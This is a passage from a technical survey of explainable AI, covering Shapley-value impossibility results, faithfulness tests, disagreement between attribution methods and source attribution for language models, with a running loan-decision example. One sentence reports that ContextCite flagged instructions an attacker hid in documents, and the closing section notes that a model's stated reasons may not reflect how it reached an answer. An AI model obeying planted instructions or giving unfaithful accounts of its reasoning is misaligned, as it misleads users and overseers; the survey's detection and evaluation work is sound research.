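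The proof extends the argument to many features by using models that add up a separate function of each feature. In these models, linearity makes a feature's score depend only on its own function, and completeness then makes that score equal the function's value at the case minus its average over the reference. We can therefore choose any behaviour near the case, rising or falling, and adjust the function elsewhere until its average gives the score we want. This works even for a score of 100, so a large score is no more reliable than a small one as a guide to how the function behaves near the case.

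The argument depends on two assumptions. First, the class of models must include piecewise linear functions whose slope changes outside the neighbourhood of the case. Bilodeau and colleagues call such a class moderately rich and note that neural networks easily qualify. Second, the reference must lie at least partly outside that neighbourhood, since otherwise there would be nowhere to bend the function without changing its behaviour near the case.

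The theorem applies to one model and one case, and it holds even if the calculated scores are exact. The result in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is different because it concerns rankings of correlated features across equally good models.

### From constructed models to trained ones

Bilodeau and colleagues partly address the objection that the proof depends on contrived functions by showing that, for simple polynomial models, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. An ordinary quadratic shows how this can happen. The function 4x − 4x² is 0 at the reference x = 0 and positive for every input between 0 and 1, so the score is always positive. But the output falls as x increases beyond ½, so the sign is misleading for half of the inputs.

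They also ran experiments on eight datasets, which included both tables and images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and examined 20 test examples per network, 1,600 cases in all. One task was recourse, which means working out which way to move a feature to get a better output. The other was identifying spurious features, which requires knowing whether the output depends on a feature at all.

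The comparison included plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the input. The theorem does not cover these three methods because their scores need not be complete. Bilodeau and colleagues concluded that once an analyst has defined the task, evaluating the model many times can outperform many of the more complex attribution methods.

### Asking the model directly

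Their alternative is to specify the change of interest, make it, and record what the model returns. For the refused applicant with a stable job, high debt and recent arrears, three evaluations are enough to test every single change:

| Change | Score before | Score after | Shapley value of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose the job | 50 | 20 | +18.75 |
| Reduce the debt | 50 | 60 | −5 |
| Clear the arrears | 50 | 80 | −11.25 |

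The signs of the Shapley values are helpful here, but an applicant could not learn from the −11.25 for arrears that clearing them would add 30 points, or from the −5 for debt that reducing it would be just enough for approval.

With continuous features, the analyst has to try many changes of different sizes. Bilodeau and colleagues' analysis implies about 20,000 model evaluations for ten features. These would take 20 seconds at a millisecond each, but they could be expensive if the provider of a large model charges for each use. Exact Shapley values may require more evaluations. Ten features form 1,024 sets, and averaging over a reference sample of 1,000 records for each set would take about a million evaluations.

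The analyst must also decide how much each feature may change and whether several may change at once. Testing one feature at a time would miss that the jobless applicant could gain 60 points by getting a stable job and clearing the arrears. *Local Stability of Rankings* (2026) looks for such combinations by sampling changes around a case. The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, and it searches for minimal changes without requiring the analyst to specify in advance how difficult each one is.

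*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) starts with a specific counterfactual and assigns importance scores by dividing the resulting difference in output among the features that changed. For the jobless applicant, the job alone would add 30 points, a clean record alone would add nothing, and the two together would add 60. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes could be made gives 45 points to the job and 15 to the clean record. *Aumann-SHAP* argues against always splitting the effect of a combination equally. It breaks the change into small steps so that the division also reflects which feature makes an interaction possible and which benefits from it later. Whichever division an analyst prefers, the applicant already knows from the counterfactual that making both changes would raise the score from 20 to 80.

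Direct querying also has limits. Each query establishes the output for only one altered input. If an analyst tries 1,000 random changes and all of them move the output in the same direction, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such changes would do otherwise, but a very irregular model might still behave differently at the applicant's exact new input. Changing one feature alone may also create an input that could not occur, as marginal averaging can. A refused applicant usually can't query the lender's model, so someone with access has to run the test.

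### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that any rule for reading the scores will fail on some pair of models, but it doesn't establish how often readers will be wrong about the models a bank or hospital uses. The polynomial result and the experiments are some evidence that the problem is more than a curiosity, but neither gives an error rate that would apply to a new model.

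The theorem's conclusion does not hold for some classes of model. For example, if the reader knows that a model is linear and knows the reference, the scores determine the slope for every feature whose value differs from its reference value. Taimeskhanov and Garreau therefore read the theorem as showing what happens when the assumptions about the model are too general. Under such general assumptions, a large positive score does not justify concluding that the feature is important to the prediction.

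Taimeskhanov and Garreau drop completeness, but that alone does not solve the problem. With one feature, their simplest score is the model's output, which is again 1 for both the rising and the falling model. Their framework also lets an analyst subtract the model's output at the case from its output at a slightly higher input, but this amounts to querying the model directly.

A more fundamental objection is that Shapley values were never meant to predict the effect of a change. In an example from the textbook chapter *Shapley Values*, a model predicts that an apartment will cost €300,000, while its average prediction is €310,000. Shapley values divide the difference of −€10,000 among the apartment's size, floor, nearby park and ban on cats, and the theorem does not affect that division. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), which studies how a prompt's wording affects a language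 model's simulated choices, draws a similar distinction. Removing one component shows what it contributes when the rest of the prompt is intact, while a Shapley value averages its contribution over many partial prompts.

This objection successfully defends the mathematics, but it also means that the score does not tell the applicant what changing an input would do. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that explanations are statistics of complicated functions, and that researchers rarely discuss how these statistics relate to the questions people intuitively ask. An average, for example, is a good statistic, but nobody should use it to infer a maximum. Similarly, a lender can report that arrears contributed −3.75 points relative to the average applicant, but should not leave the applicant to infer that clearing them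 would help.

There is also a practical case for tolerating flawed methods. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* criticises "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on these methods until researchers have settled exactly what they measure. A developer looking for bugs can test a suspicious score directly and loses little if the lead is false, much less than an applicant who spends a year paying off arrears because of a misread score.

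### How much a reader has to know about the model

Günther and colleagues extend the problem beyond complete and linear methods in the November 2026 revision of their paper. They start with all the models that a reader considers possible. Learning the prediction rules out some of them, and learning the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if, for some finite sample of other inputs, it also narrows down the combinations of predictions that the model could make there. Otherwise it is uninformative, even if it correctly describes the case itself.

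| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function with a limited slope that changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP with marginal averaging | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Rule that holds for most, but not all, inputs it covers | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
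| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Closest counterfactual | none of the classes above | any of the classes above |

The result for gradients qualifies their success in the one-input example. A gradient gives the exact direction for an infinitely small change, but real changes are larger. Günther and colleagues add tiny wiggles to linear functions. The wiggles barely affect the predictions but can give the gradient at a particular point almost any value. Limiting the slope does not help if the slope can still change abruptly from one point to the next.

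SHAP can fail to show how changing an input would change the prediction, even for a model that just adds up one curve per feature. Each score is then exactly right, since it equals the height of that feature's curve at the case minus the curve's average height. But the height at one point reveals little about the rest of the curve, which may jump anywhere else. Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of cases, so explaining more cases doesn't solve the problem.

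The last two rows of the table differ because a guarantee gives the reader information about more inputs. An ordinary counterfactual shows that one altered input would get the other decision. If it is also the closest such input, every smaller change must leave the decision as it is, so the reader learns about a whole region of inputs. Common search programs can't guarantee that they have found the closest one. A rule with no exceptions is also informative about many inputs, because it fixes the decision for every input it covers.

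Günther and colleagues count an explanation as informative only if it rules out some behaviour with certainty, and they leave weaker, probabilistic conclusions to future work. They still accept uninformative explanations as heuristics for exploring data or finding errors in code. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend supplying information about the model's complexity or stability along with the explanation. In the loan example, an applicant who was told that the formula is linear could use the −3.75, since dividing it by −½ gives the 7.5 points that a clean record would add.

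### Scores designed for narrower questions

Some researchers have changed what the scores measure instead of restricting the model. In response to the theorem, *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) replaces the population with small random changes around the case, and the expected output with its variance. A feature's score then reflects how much less the output varies when that feature is held fixed, and behaviour far from the case has little effect on the scores. In the paper's experiments, the method outperformed LIME and a common sampling version of SHAP.

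VARSHAP still divides a total among the features, but the total is the local variance rather than the difference from a reference prediction. For a linear model, the size of a feature's score is its squared weight times the variance of the changes. In the one-input example, the falling model's slope is twice as steep as the rising model's, so its score would be about four times as large. Squaring removes the sign of the slope, so the score shows that the falling model is more sensitive but not that its output is falling. The score can help someone find the features a model depends on locally, but it doesn't tell an applicant whether to raise or lower an input.

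*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a partly positive answer for the model as a whole. Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset and discard the features with the smallest averages. A feature discarded this way can still affect the model's output, even if its SHAP value is zero for every real case. In one of the paper's examples, all the data lie on a ring, and the output clearly varies with both features. But marginal averaging also uses the model's outputs off the ring, which make the first feature's SHAP values exactly zero.

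Shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values fixes this, because it produces combinations of values both on and off the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for all such combinations, the model's output does not depend on that feature anywhere among them. They also show that if the average over the shuffled data is small, removing the feature has only a small effect on predictions, even when a program estimates the SHAP values by sampling. A developer can use these values to decide which features to drop if a small average effect is acceptable. A small average does not show whether a particular applicant's score depends on the feature, because a large effect on a few people may barely change the average.

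## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

The loan formula is short enough to check an explanation of it by hand. Nobody can do that for a large neural network, so researchers have devised tests that estimate how faithful an explanation is to the model. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to its user. A list of symptoms that agrees with medical textbooks is plausible even if the model ignored every symptom on it.

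Rizzo and colleagues also divide an explanation into evidence taken from the model, such as a gradient, and an interpretation of that evidence. The interpretation is a hypothesis about how the model reaches its output. Even when a gradient is computed correctly, an interpretation such as "this pixel mattered most" may be false. Faithfulness tests are meant to check these interpretations.

### Removing features in order of score

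The most common test is deletion. The tester ranks the features by importance score, replaces the top one with a neutral value, records the model's output, and continues down the list. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly. A related test, insertion, starts with every feature at a neutral value and restores them in ranked order. The output should then rise quickly if the ranking is faithful.

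The applicant with a stable job, low debt and a clean record scores 90 because of these three features. We remove a feature by setting it to 0. Two explanations of the score might both rank the job first but disagree about which feature comes second.

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Average | Scores during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, clean record, low debt | 30, 30, 20 | 26.7 | 50, 80, 90 | 73.3 |
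| Job, low debt, clean record | 30, 20, 20 | 23.3 | 50, 60, 90 | 66.7 |

A low average is better for deletion and a high one for insertion, so each ranking wins one test. The results differ because a clean record adds 30 points if the applicant has a stable job and nothing otherwise. Compared with an applicant who has none of the three advantages, this applicant has Shapley values of 45 for the job, 15 for the record and 10 for debt, so a correct Shapley explanation loses the deletion test.

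A good deletion result shows that the top-ranked features had a large effect when the tester removed them in that order and with that replacement. A different replacement can reverse the ranking, even for a linear model. Suppose the model is 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Replacing x₁ with 0 lowers the output by 3, and replacing x₂ with 0 lowers it by 5, so x₂ should rank first. If the tester instead replaces each feature with its average, say 0 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, the output falls by 3 and 1, so x₁ should rank first.

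In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result about whole methods. For linear models, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients achieve the best possible deletion score when the replacement is zero, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do so when the tester adds random noise. They also compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking depended heavily on the replacement. A published ranking therefore means little if readers don't know which replacement the testers used.

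Removing features also produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with grey holes in it. Sara Hooker and colleagues, as reported by Picard and colleagues, argued that this makes it hard to tell whether the model does worse because it lost information or because the input is strange. Insertion is especially prone to this problem because it starts from an image that contains only the replacement. Its rankings of methods were more stable than those from deletion, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the natural ones. They suspect that insertion favours methods that quickly turn the image back into something the model recognises, which would make its rankings stable but not accurate. They found no existing replacement that avoided the problem, because those that removed more information also made the images less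 natural.

### Retraining or scrambling the model

Hooker and colleagues proposed deleting the top-ranked features from every example, training a new model on what is left, and measuring how much accuracy falls. The new model is trained on examples with those features missing, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the drop in accuracy. A large drop shows that the deleted features carried information the others could not replace.

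The test can still mislead, because the retrained model is not the model the explanation describes. Suppose the lender's data contain two copies of the job feature and the original model uses only the first. A faithful explanation gives that copy a high score, but a model retrained without it can switch to the second copy and lose no accuracy. Retraining therefore measures predictive importance rather than the functional importance that a faithful explanation should capture.

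Randomising the model's weights is a weaker test, but it is quick and has exposed some serious failures. Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, step by step, and checked whether the explanations changed. They also trained networks on random labels, from which a network can learn nothing real about the classes. Raskutti and colleagues recount that some methods that highlight parts of an image were insensitive to the model or the labels. An image produced by such a method can't show what the network learned about dogs, even if it traces a dog's outline convincingly.

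Passing this test shows only that the scores depend on the weights. A method that computed every score correctly and then reversed all the signs would also pass.

### Comparing scores with a known truth

Testers rarely know the correct explanation for real data, so they create synthetic data in which only certain features determine the outcome. They then train an accurate model on it and check whether the importance scores pick out those features. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that an accurate model may not rely on the intended features. If it relies on a shortcut instead, a faithful explanation will highlight the shortcut and fail the test.

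Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid this by deriving the true importance of each feature from the model's behaviour instead of from how the data were generated. They build on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images in which the class depends on the combination of parts such as beak, wings and tail. To measure how much the wings matter, for example, they remove the wings, fill in the background, and record how far the model's output falls. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble ones the model was trained on. They extend the approach to silhouettes, time series and tables, test nine explanation methods, and find significant limitations.

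This procedure also depends on a definition of importance. Removing one part at a time measures how much the prediction changes when everything else stays in place. By this measure, low debt and the clean record each have zero importance for the approval of the applicant with all three advantages, even though losing both would reverse the decision.

For tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower a feature by one small step and measure the effect, so their ground truth resembles a slope. SHAP with a reference of zero instead measures the effect of the whole change from zero to the input value. A low score may therefore only mean that SHAP measures a different quantity from the one the test measures.

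### Why the tests disagree

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports an earlier finding by Tomsett and colleagues that several popular faithfulness measures are only weakly correlated, and that the method that scores best on one often scores worst on another. The paper recommends using several measures and reporting where they conflict.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the conflict can occur even when everyone computes the measures perfectly. They compare three:

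- **Comprehensiveness:** how far the output falls when the tester removes the selected features. A larger fall is better.
- **Sufficiency:** how far the output falls when the tester keeps only the selected features. A smaller fall is better.
- **Infidelity:** the average squared error when the tester uses the scores to predict how the output will respond to altered inputs. A smaller error is better.

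Any two of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, one explanation for the applicant who scores 90 might select the job and the clean record. Removing those two features lowers the score by 60, and keeping only them lowers it by 10. Another explanation might select the job and low debt, in which case removing them lowers the score by 70 and keeping only them lowers it by 30. The second explanation is better by comprehensiveness, but the first is better by sufficiency.

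Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight measures, which differ in the altered inputs they use, the response they count in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. The underlying difficulty is that a list of important features could mean that the prediction depends on those features, or that those features are enough to produce it. A tester has to decide which of these the reader should be able to conclude before choosing a measure.

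Suppose a credit-scoring model adds 4 units to an applicant's risk score for a short credit history and heavy use of available credit, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 units equally, 2 each, so a notice that names the two largest contributions lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would remove all 4 units. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

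Ranking features by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in others. If a penalty applies whenever either of two problems is present, and both are, correcting only one has no effect, so neither would appear on the list.

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement. It tested 13 explanation methods on models that read scanned documents, using 17 measures of faithfulness and other properties, such as simplicity. Several faithfulness measures, including a form of deletion and a form of sufficiency, ranked the methods similarly. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with the other faithfulness measures. Infidelity gave almost every method the same value. Monotonicity, a pass-or-fail check on whether the output moves steadily in one direction, nearly always gave a fail because slight noise was enough to break the pattern.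 Some of the disagreement in this setting therefore came from measures that did not distinguish between the methods, which is a different problem from the one Shanklin and colleagues describe.

The agreement doesn't prove that the remaining measures are right, because they share many assumptions. Saifullah and colleagues used the same replacement values in the tests as in the explanation methods. Occlusion, which scores small parts of the input by replacing them and recording the change, came out as the most faithful method. Since the deletion tests do much the same thing, occlusion may have had an advantage.

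Researchers can also test the faithfulness measures themselves. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes diagnosticity, which is how often a measure scores a faithful explanation better than an unfaithful one. Calculating it requires pairs of explanations in which the more faithful one is already known. Chan and colleagues, who introduced the idea, compared faithful explanations with random ones. Telling those apart is easier than the choice a developer usually faces, between two explanations that both look reasonable.

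### When methods disagree about the same model

Explanation methods can also contradict one another. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem, according to *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods. They interviewed data scientists, showed them conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and asked how they would choose. Many relied on rules of thumb, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

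More recently, Saifullah and colleagues examined a model that classifies scanned pages from their text, layout and appearance. They took the top 10% of features by importance and counted how many came from each type of input. On one large collection of documents, the model's attention weights, which control how strongly it combines different parts of the input, suggested that it relied mainly on the image, which accounted for up to 80% of these features. Integrated Gradients suggested that it relied mainly on the text. Both methods were among the four best in the average faithfulness ranking across all the experiments, so a good average result did not show which account of this model was correct.

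Part of the conflict may arise because Integrated Gradients sometimes gave a word's text a large positive score and its position a large negative one. The two cancel when added, but each can still count among the most important features. The methods did agree on some details. For one page that the model classified as a budget, attention weights, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all gave noticeable importance to the word "ESTIMATE".

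Two methods that disagree may both be right if they use different outputs, references or ways of removing features. Averaging their scores would not help, because the scores measure different things and the average may measure neither. If the methods match in these choices and still disagree, a developer can test the specific point in dispute, for instance by changing the text while leaving the image alone. The change has to be realistic, or the test will have the same weakness as deletion. Being able to choose among explanations also makes manipulation possible, and Shanklin and colleagues warn that providers can select explanations that are difficult to contest.

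### Correlated features and equally good models

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may change when a developer retrains the model. Suppose a lender's data include income and debt-to-income ratio, which tend to be strongly correlated. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, while another, with different random choices, may produce an equally accurate model that relies mainly on the ratio.

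In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads proved in May 2026 that no ranking of the features can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking follows each model's importance scores, a stable ranking is the same for all the models, and a complete ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the one in which scores add up.

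To prove this, suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it must put either income or the ratio first. If it puts income first, then because it is stable, it must also put income first for the second model. But the second model gives the ratio a higher score, so a faithful ranking of that model must put the ratio first, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts the ratio first instead, the first model produces the same contradiction.

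Suppose, for example, that x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the outcome equals their shared value. The models 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both predict perfectly. With marginal averaging, x₁ scores nine times as high as x₂ in the first model, and the reverse is true in the second. Caraker and colleagues formulated the theorem for global importance, but the same argument applies to a single prediction whenever two models order its features differently.

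The theorem doesn't establish how often good models disagree, so Caraker and colleagues measured it. For each of 77 public datasets, they trained 20 models made of decision trees, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of correlated features, more than 10% of the models reversed the majority's order. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. Because one unstable pair is enough, datasets with many features have more chances to qualify, and the 68% does not mean that most rankings are unreliable throughout.

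The order of two correlated features can be unstable when they are also similar in importance. In a dataset of breast tumours, two measurements of size had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order differed in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected if the order were random. In data on 32,581 LendingClub loans, three pairs of features were correlated, but none had an unstable order because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

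Where the conditions hold, the consequences for applicants could be serious. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal would have depended on which model was used. This figure illustrates what can happen, but because the data were synthetic, it doesn't estimate how often it happens at real lenders.

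The two main options are to explain a single model, accepting that retraining may change the ranking, or to train many models, average their importance scores, and report a tie when the averages don't differ reliably. In the numerical example, averaging gives both features a weight of 0.5. Their combined weight is 1 in either model, so a report can give that total for the pair and describe the two features as interchangeable.

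Averaging may take many models. In simulated data, averaging over 25 models brought reversals below 1%. For the two tumour measurements, it reduced them only from 44.8% with one model to 29.8%. Reversals reached zero with 50 models, but that is weak evidence because the experiment had only 50 models to draw from. Switching to conditional Shapley values also doesn't remove the conflict when the correlated features have equal causal effects.

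Which option is better depends on the question. A scientist who wants to identify good predictors of disease should care about stability, since a finding that depends on the random seed will not replicate. But Raskutti and colleagues point out that a stable result can still measure the wrong kind of relevance. An applicant refused a loan needs to know about the model that made the decision, and an average over 25 models may give weight to a feature that this model hardly used. But if the reason for the same refusal would change with the lender's next model, the applicant has grounds to ask how much the current reason means.

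### How much truth an explanation needs

Rudin argues that a separate explanation cannot match a black-box model on every input, which is a serious objection to relying on such explanations in high-stakes decisions. If one explanation in ten is wrong and users can't tell which, they have no good reason to rely on any of them.

The philosopher Will Fleisher replies in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that scientists often learn from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. No real gas is like that, but the law still helps to explain why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. Fleisher argues that a simple model fitted to a complex one can likewise give people genuine understanding of the original, even though it misrepresents it.

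The loan model shows the strength and limits of this reply. The narrowly focused LIME explanation of the refused applicant, with its weights of 30, 10 and 30, corresponds to the formula 20 + 30J + 10D + 30A. This formula is simpler than the real one because it has no product, and it gives the correct score for six of the eight kinds of applicant. For the two kinds with a clean record but no stable job, its score is 30 points too high.

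A loan officer who deals only with applicants in stable jobs could use the simplified formula without making a mistake. The formula would be harmful for an unemployed applicant with arrears, because it implies that clearing the arrears would add 30 points when it would add none. Whether the error is acceptable depends on whether it affects the reader's question, and an overall percentage of correct answers doesn't show that.

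Fleisher's comparison works best when people know where the simplification fails. Physicists have measured real gases and know that the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressure. We know where the simplified loan formula fails only because we can read the original. A user given a list of weights for a neural network usually has no such information, so Rudin's objection still applies. Testing the explanation on different kinds of cases can reveal some of its limits, which the explainer can then state. In the loan example, the explainer would have to add that a clean record helps only applicants with a stable job. The explanation would then be exact, but it would also just restate the lender's formula.

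## Importance scores for language models

A language model takes a text from a user, called the prompt, and generates a response. Both are made up of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, a program picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The loan formula had three features and produced one number, whereas a prompt may have thousands of tokens and the response may run to several pages.

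Suppose a lender gives a language model an applicant's file and has it write the decision letter. The file includes these sentences:

1. The applicant has worked at the same firm for six years.
2. The applicant missed two loan payments in March.
3. The bank later confirmed that the missed payments were its own error.

### What counts as a feature and as the output

Scoring every token gives the finest detail, but it takes a lot of computation, and a score for the word "its" means little to a reader. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) scores sentences as a compromise, because a score for a whole paragraph may not show which part mattered.

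Removing a sentence can change the meaning of those that remain. Without sentence 3, sentence 2 is evidence that the applicant is a bad payer. Removing sentence 2 instead leaves sentence 3 referring to missed payments that the file never mentions. One score per sentence can't show this dependence, so *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) also scores combinations of features. On long inputs, it reconstructed language models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each feature separately.

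Deletion can also leave a text that no person would write, so some programs fill the gap with other text. This choice can change which method scores higher. In one task in *ICE* (2026), Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another. When the program deleted text, scores based on attention weights had a win rate of 86.4% on the paper's faithfulness test and did better than scores based on gradients. When it filled the gaps with retrieved text, the win rate for attention fell to 42.6% and the rate for gradients rose to 83.4%.

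Analysts often measure the output by keeping the original response fixed and calculating its probability. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) sums the log-probabilities of all the response's tokens. If deleting sentence 2 lowers the probability of the words "we cannot approve the loan" from 0.6 to 0.06, their log-probability falls by about 2.3.

Explaining the whole letter this way could be misleading. The line in the file that gives the applicant's name might get the highest score, because the model could hardly have written the greeting without it, even if the name had nothing to do with the refusal. An analyst who wants to explain the refusal should score each line only by its importance to the words that express the refusal. *TokenShapley* (2025) computes a separate set of scores for each token of the response.

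Analysts without access to these probabilities can let the model write a new response to each altered prompt and measure its similarity to the original. But "we can approve the loan" and "we cannot approve the loan" have almost the same wording, so a crude measure might miss the difference that matters most. Programs also often pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce two different responses, and a sentence with no influence can appear to have some. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that Shapley values keep their usual guarantees under some ways of handling this randomness but not others.

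### FeatureSHAP

Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, introduced FeatureSHAP, which uses the similarity approach. They applied it to two tasks: writing code from a description and summarising existing code. It has four steps:

1. A splitter divides the input into meaningful units. For a description, GPT-4.1-mini cuts the text into segments, and the program checks that they reproduce the original exactly when joined. For code, a parser separates the function's declaration and its main statements.
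2. A modifier deletes different combinations of units, and the model responds to each shortened input.
3. A comparator rates each response's similarity to the original from 0 to 1. For code, it uses a measure that covers wording, syntax and the flow of data. For summaries, it uses one that compares meaning.
4. The program computes each unit's Shapley value, with similarity as the quantity to divide, and reports the results as shares of 1.

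Suppose a prompt consists of two units, "sort the list" and "in descending order", and the similarity is 0 with neither unit, 0.6 with only the first, 0.1 with only the second and 1 with both. Averaging the similarity each unit adds over the two possible orders gives the first unit (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75 and the second (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25. Grouping tokens into units also reduces computation. A prompt of 200 tokens has 2²⁰⁰ possible combinations, but if the splitter turns it into eight units, there are only 256.

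To test the method, Vitale and colleagues inserted irrelevant text into prompts and kept only the cases in which the model's output did not change. Some insertions were nonsense, such as a sentence about zebras navigating caves by sonar, and others came from a different programming task. The table shows the average share of importance that the inserted text received, as a range across GPT-4.1-nano and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder.

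| Task and inserted text | FeatureSHAP | Scores from GPT-5-mini | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, nonsense | 0.010–0.029 | not tested | 0.161–0.180 |
| Summarising code, nonsense | 0.017–0.049 | not tested | 0.173–0.194 |
| Writing code, text from another task | 0.009–0.025 | 0.014–0.028 | 0.146–0.170 |
| Summarising code, text from another task | 0.017–0.035 | 0.022–0.031 | 0.163–0.190 |

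FeatureSHAP easily beat random scores, and its median was 0 in every setting. GPT-5-mini was a more informative baseline, because it had to estimate the scores from only the prompt and the output. FeatureSHAP did significantly better in six of eight comparisons, but GPT-5-mini had the lower average in three. Vitale and colleagues point out that GPT-5-mini can recognise out-of-place text without any information about how the model being explained behaves. A method can therefore do well on this test without being faithful, and the test doesn't check whether the scores rank the relevant units correctly.

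Zero may not even be the correct score for the inserted text. The researchers confirmed that the text did not change the model's response to the full prompt, but a Shapley value also depends on the responses to shortened prompts, and an unrelated sentence about zebras might well change those.

They also asked 37 people from their academic network to rate six explanations. About 70% were master's or doctoral students, and 19% worked in industry. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness, although one example had a median of 3 for faithfulness. To rate faithfulness, participants judged whether the highlighted parts were the most important ones behind the output. They couldn't check this independently, so the ratings are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. One participant worried about accepting code that met the highlighted requirements and ignored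 the rest. The survey had no comparison group and did not measure whether the scores improved anyone's decisions.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

Many assistants answer questions from documents, such as search results, that a program adds to the prompt as context. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea behind LIME to find which sentences in the context led to a particular statement. It deletes a random selection of sentences, half of them on average, and computes the probability that the model would still write the statement. It repeats this at least 32 times, which was enough in one example with 98 sentences. It then fits a linear function whose weights serve as the scores, most of which are zero.

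Importance scores identify the text that caused a model's statement, whereas an ordinary citation points to text that supports it. If the model misreads a passage, that passage can cause a statement it doesn't support. Readers can check whether the highest-scoring sentences support the statement.

In the lender's case, sentence 2 would probably score high for a letter that refuses the loan because of missed payments. The score of sentence 3 matters just as much. If it is near zero, the refusal would have been about as likely without the bank's admission of error, which suggests that the model ignored the admission. A loan officer who saw this would have good reason to overrule the letter.

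In experiments, Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it was given only the sentences ContextCite scored highest than when it was given the whole context. In tests where an attacker had hidden instructions in a document, ContextCite gave the hidden text the top score more than 95% of the time.

Running the model 32 times for every statement takes a lot of computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes AT2, a method that does most of the computation in advance. It uses deletions in 2,000 training examples to learn which of the model's attention weights predict the effect of removing text. This takes about 64,000 runs, but AT2 can then score a new response in less than half the time of a single run, with similar accuracy. It can also trace an answer to sentences in the reasoning that some models write before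 they respond.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage in a manual that correctly states which version of a software library supports a command. If the model learned this fact in training, deleting the passage changes nothing, so the passage scores near zero even though it supports the answer.

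Trinh and colleagues studied the problem by training three models, LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They then gave the models questions, each with six passages, three from those documents and three from documents the models had not seen. They tried to tell which passages contained knowledge the model already had, using the scores of four methods, including ContextCite. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

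The researchers devised their own rules for turning scores into guesses, and the four methods were not designed for this task. Still, the result shows that a near-zero score does not prove that a passage is irrelevant or that a statement has no support. Two passages that state the same fact can also hide each other's influence, although ContextCite partly avoids this because its random deletions sometimes remove both.

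### Reasons that a model states for itself

A language model can also explain its answers in words. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and a user can ask any chat model to justify a response afterwards. Such text can describe a rule, an exception or a link between two sentences, while a score shows only that a sentence mattered. But the model generates this text the same way it generates any other text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such explanations are therefore unlikely to reflect introspection, and adds that asking for one may change the answer.

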